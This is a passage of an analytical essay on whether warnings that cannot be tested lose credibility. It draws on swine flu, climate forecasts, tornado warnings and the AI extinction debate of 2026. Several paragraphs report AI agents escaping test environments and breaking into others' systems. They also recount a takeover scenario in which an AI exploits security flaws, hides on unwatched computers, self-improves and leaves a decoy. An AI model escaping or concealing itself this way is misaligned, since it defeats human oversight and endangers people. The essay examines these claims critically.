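Their case is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. Suppose the vaccine would kill 30 people, and that vaccinating everyone in advance, instead of waiting for a second outbreak, would save 10,000 lives in a pandemic. The threshold for going ahead is then:

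30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

Even the adviser whose estimate had dropped from 2% to 0.6% by August should have voted to continue. If waiting would cost only 1,000 lives, the threshold rises to 3%, and only people who had started at about 10% or more should have continued. (In August nobody yet knew about the 30 deaths, which makes the case for continuing look stronger still, though the money and the disruption to other health work also belong on the cost side.)

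So the decision depended heavily on how much harm a delay would do. CDC's staff thought even a short delay would be too long, but sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. Answering Alexander's question would have forced the two groups to compare their reasons in March. Ford may have been right to continue, but he couldn't tell from the advice he received.

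Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred a trigger, with the government making the vaccine immediately but starting injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. They admit that hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Krause thinks the government may have acted too soon on swine flu in 1976. Officials who learned only from that case would have learned to wait, but he thinks the government may also have acted too slowly on AIDS a few years later, when he was still in charge of the institute.

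### Forty-eight dates that passed

People in and around Washington came to remember the swine flu programme as a fiasco because the pandemic was expected in a particular season and didn't arrive. Most of the evidence about lost credibility comes from warnings that, like this one, were testable and turned out to be wrong.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970, according to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates given in 48 of them had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The average forecast put the catastrophe 22 years ahead if made before 2000 and 21 years ahead if made later, which is near enough to call for action now but too far off for most listeners to check.

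Forecasters who admit uncertainty seem to get less attention. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, measured by the number of search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. But fame could explain part of the pattern. The then Prince Charles, one of their examples of a repeatedly wrong forecaster, would get many search results however he phrased a prediction.

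How badly should 48 failures damage the next warning? Suppose every forecaster had claimed only a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the catastrophes were independent. The chance that all 48 dates would pass quietly is:

0.9^48 = about 0.6%

If each of the 48 forecasts had claimed a 1% chance, the chance of all 48 failing would be 62%. A forecaster who admits uncertainty can therefore easily excuse one failure, but a long run of failures across a whole field is excusable only if the claimed risks were small. This calculation is too harsh if the forecasts overlap. If all 48 had described the same event and given it a 10% chance, the chance of all 48 failing would be 90%.

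Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science, and Fischbeck compares the pattern to the story of the boy who cried wolf. This is plausible, but their study counted forecasts and search results and did not measure whether trust had fallen. Its 48 expired forecasts also could not include warnings without a date, so forecasters who stayed vague were not counted as wrong.

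### When most alarms are false

Tornado warnings provide a better test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. About three in four are false alarms. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

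JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found almost the opposite in 2019. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. The false alarm rate people perceived did not correlate with the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves.

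Simmons and Sutter counted casualties in real storms, while the survey relied on what people said they did. Casualties matter more, but if residents don't know how common false alarms are, it's hard to see how false alarms could make them complacent. Perhaps false alarms influence residents through local officials and broadcasters, or perhaps counties with many false alarms are more dangerous for another reason. Either way, many people still respond to the warnings, even though most are false.

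One reason may be that the forecasters never promise a tornado every time. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark ran experiments in which a forecaster called an outcome unlikely and it occurred anyway. Participants thought less of the forecaster afterwards, but their opinion fell least when the forecast had been a number, such as 20%, rather than just the word "unlikely". The same may hold for a warner whose precursor fails to appear. A warner who had given it an 80% chance could point out that it would be absent one time in five, which is harder to do after saying only that it was "likely".

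### Nobody has tested silence

These studies all compare failed warnings with successful ones, or failed forecasts that were worded differently. A direct test would give people the same warning with and without a statement of what would prove it wrong, then measure whom they believed before and after the result came in. None of the studies did this, so the claim that an untestable alarm damages its author's credibility rests mainly on inference.

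The most closely related experiments suggest that untestable beliefs can even have advantages. In 2015, Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published four experiments on religion and politics. When the researchers led religious people to see their beliefs as untestable, those people held them with more conviction. When participants faced facts that threatened their beliefs, the religious ones gave reasons that were harder to test, and political partisans recast questions of fact as matters of moral opinion.

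This is evidence about people who already believe. It suggests that an untestable warning could keep its supporters loyal without winning over anyone else, which is a problem for a warner who needs a government to act. Nobody has run the experiment with warnings about technology, so we can only guess whether the same happens there.

### The case for dismissing AI warnings

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, treats the lack of a test as a reason to reject the warnings altogether. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to reconstruct his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. It runs roughly as follows, with some steps that the models supplied because he had left them unstated:

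- Arguments that AI will destroy humanity offer no testable hypotheses.
- Claims without testable hypotheses are speculation of a religious kind, not science.
- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and this claim is extraordinary.
- The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that it follows rules blindly.
- The warnings are therefore unfounded.

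A claim isn't unfounded just because it is untestable. If people can't test a claim, they are left with their starting estimate of its probability, which could be 30% or one in a million. Andreessen gets to a very low number by treating the claim as extraordinary from the beginning. People who expect a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one find the claim fairly ordinary, and calling it untestable doesn't settle whether they or Andreessen are right.

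The researchers paired this with an earlier interview in which Yudkowsky described a specific sequence where an AI that can find security flaws gets onto the internet, moves to computers that nobody is watching, improves itself there and becomes able to kill everyone. According to the models' comparison, the two men fundamentally disagree about whether the warnings are testable and coherent.

Andreessen's complaint is fair about only the later part of Yudkowsky's sequence, because the early part can be tested. Yudkowsky predicted that capable AIs would break out through security holes, and in 2026 some did, as he and his co-authors have recounted. But he also said that a superintelligent AI would hide its escape and leave a decoy behind. At that stage his theory predicts that everything will look normal, as Warren's did about sabotage in California.

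Koçak and colleagues also compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction from the same podcast. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over claims about causes and forecasts. Disputes over present facts were much rarer than the number of factual claims would suggest. Research and time can in principle settle questions about causes and forecasts, so the lack of agreed tests is more harmful, though the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week search showed that success isn't guaranteed.

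### Forecasts or plans?

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that people who warn about AI belong to the same tradition as Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they drew on what engineers and executives said they intended to build, and investors then gave the companies enormous sums to build it. This concerns him more than whether the forecasts can fail.

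If that is right, successful predictions about AI's abilities are weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. Suppose someone who merely copied the companies' plans would get a prediction right 60% of the time, and someone who deeply understood AI would get it right 70% of the time. A correct prediction then favours understanding by a likelihood ratio of only 1.17. A forecaster would earn more credit by correctly predicting something the companies did not intend, such as agents breaking out of their test environments.

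Recht goes too far in saying that the companies also want the catastrophe. They plan to build a very powerful AI, but they don't plan for it to kill everyone. A theory about what happens when plans go wrong needs some basis other than those plans.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi demands that warnings about AI come with a mechanism, rather than a test that could disprove them. She argues that there is no rational basis for worrying that a machine will build a machine more intelligent than people, because nobody can say which operations it would carry out to do so. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this "proves too much", because it would rule out concern about any technology that nobody has yet invented. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain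 reaction the next day. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, even the letter about atomic weapons that Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 had no rational basis.

Häggström is right that people can have good reason to fear a device they don't know how to build. But Szilard's story shows that they may still have a way to test that fear. A chain reaction needed an element that gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and Szilard looked for one. By December 1938 he had failed so often that he told the British Admiralty his secret patent on the idea was no longer worth keeping. That month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium released the neutrons he needed, and the letter to Roosevelt followed in August.

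Szilard could not have designed a working bomb in 1938, but he knew which experimental result would make him worry less, and he did worry less when he kept getting it. His relief was mistaken, because he had been testing the wrong elements. People who warn about AI can likewise refuse to explain how to build a superintelligence and still say what they expect to see before one exists.

### Paying for other people's failures

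Most of the dismissals that followed a burst of AI warnings in September 2026 were less philosophical. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks AI has many real risks but that a decade of talk about doom has mainly enriched the companies. Jones (2026) found no evidence behind the latest warnings and wrote that earlier alarms had come to nothing, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, which also opposes the industry. The summary of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

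*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial in Issues & Insights, discounted the new warnings about AI because Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation in 1970 and President Carter had said in 1977 that the world could run out of proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. A warner who offers no test may be especially exposed to this, since readers who can't check the warning will judge it by older, similar-sounding ones on other subjects.

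The editorial also quotes a 2018 warning, which it attributes to Greta Thunberg, that humanity had five years to give up fossil fuels or climate change would wipe it out. The editorial treats this as a failed prediction. But the five years were a deadline for action, and the warning gave no date for the catastrophe, so humanity's survival past 2023 doesn't refute it. A warner who leaves out the date can still be accused of being wrong, because readers may supply a date themselves.

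### A resignation in September

The events of that September suggest that untestable warnings do not ruin credibility. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 170 million people viewed the thread, according to *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (Tharp, 2026), though such counts usually include repeat views. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Within 48 hours, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had issued statements. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill.

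Politicians responded to the warnings even though neither came with a statement of what would prove it wrong. The word "could" is compatible with anything that happens by 2030, and ten safe years would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast.

The year's events probably don't deserve the credit instead of the argument. AI agents had been breaking into other people's systems all summer, yet on 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described a Congress focused on other matters despite several such incidents. The argument was not new either. Tharp counts at least four insiders who had quit and warned the public in earlier years, to little effect, and Gioino (2026), in *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations*, describes an old fight that officials had stayed quiet about.

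| | Before the incidents of 2026 | After them |
|---|---|---|
| No insider in the news | Years of failed bills | Congress quiet on 4 September |
| An insider resigns with a warning | At least four cases, little effect | Dozens of statements within 48 hours |

The pattern suggests that it took both the incidents, which made an old argument easier to believe, and a person who gave up a job over that argument, which made the incidents harder to ignore. This is only a guess, because the last box has a single case and the comparison has flaws. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and one of the incidents became public only on the day Irwin wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned, so his thread can't have prompted the bill.

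Public opinion had moved less suddenly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News, before any of these incidents, 53% of American adults already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions differ, so the figures don't show a rise of 20 points.

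Answers to the same question asked at different times are more revealing. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events and could hear the same arguments. When a warning has no test that both sides accept, people may judge it by whether they trust the person giving it.

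Some of the hostile reactions fit this explanation. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Marcus, who thinks the extinction warning is absurd, defended Coxon against claims that he was a Democratic operative. If Coxon had named a test that could prove him wrong, it would not have stopped such attacks, but it would have given people something to discuss besides his motives.

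The influence also had limits. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that the chance to pass a law before the November elections was essentially gone. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In data that Tharp cites, voters ranked AI 29th among their concerns, although it had gained more importance in a year than any other issue.

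Suppose Congress paused AI development because AI could kill everyone by 2030, and 2028 passed without a catastrophe. Unless the law stated what would count as evidence, a president asked to lift the pause would be in the same position as Ford in August 1976, because AI could still kill everyone by the deadline. The other side's alarm has the same defect. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, insisted that any action by Congress would hand the AI race to China, but he didn't say what would prove him wrong.
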